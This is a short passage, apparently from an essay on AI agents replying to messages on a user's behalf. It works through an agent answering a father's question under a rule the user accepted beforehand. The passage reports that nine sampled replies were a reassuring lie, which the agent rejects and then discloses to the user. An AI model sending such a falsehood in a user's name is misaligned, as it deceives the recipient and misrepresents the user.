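An agent that answers the father's messages has to send a single reply rather than all three views when he writes, "How are things at home?" The user should approve the reply first if there is time. Otherwise the agent needs a rule the user accepted beforehand, such as "say nothing false in my name and reveal nothing private". Choosing the rule after seeing the samples would let the developer justify almost any reply. Under the rule above, the agent changes the subject. It then shows the user the message it sent, the rule it applied, and the rejected options with their reasons, here a reassuring lie (nine samples) and the truth (four samples). The user can still tell the father the truth at the next visit.
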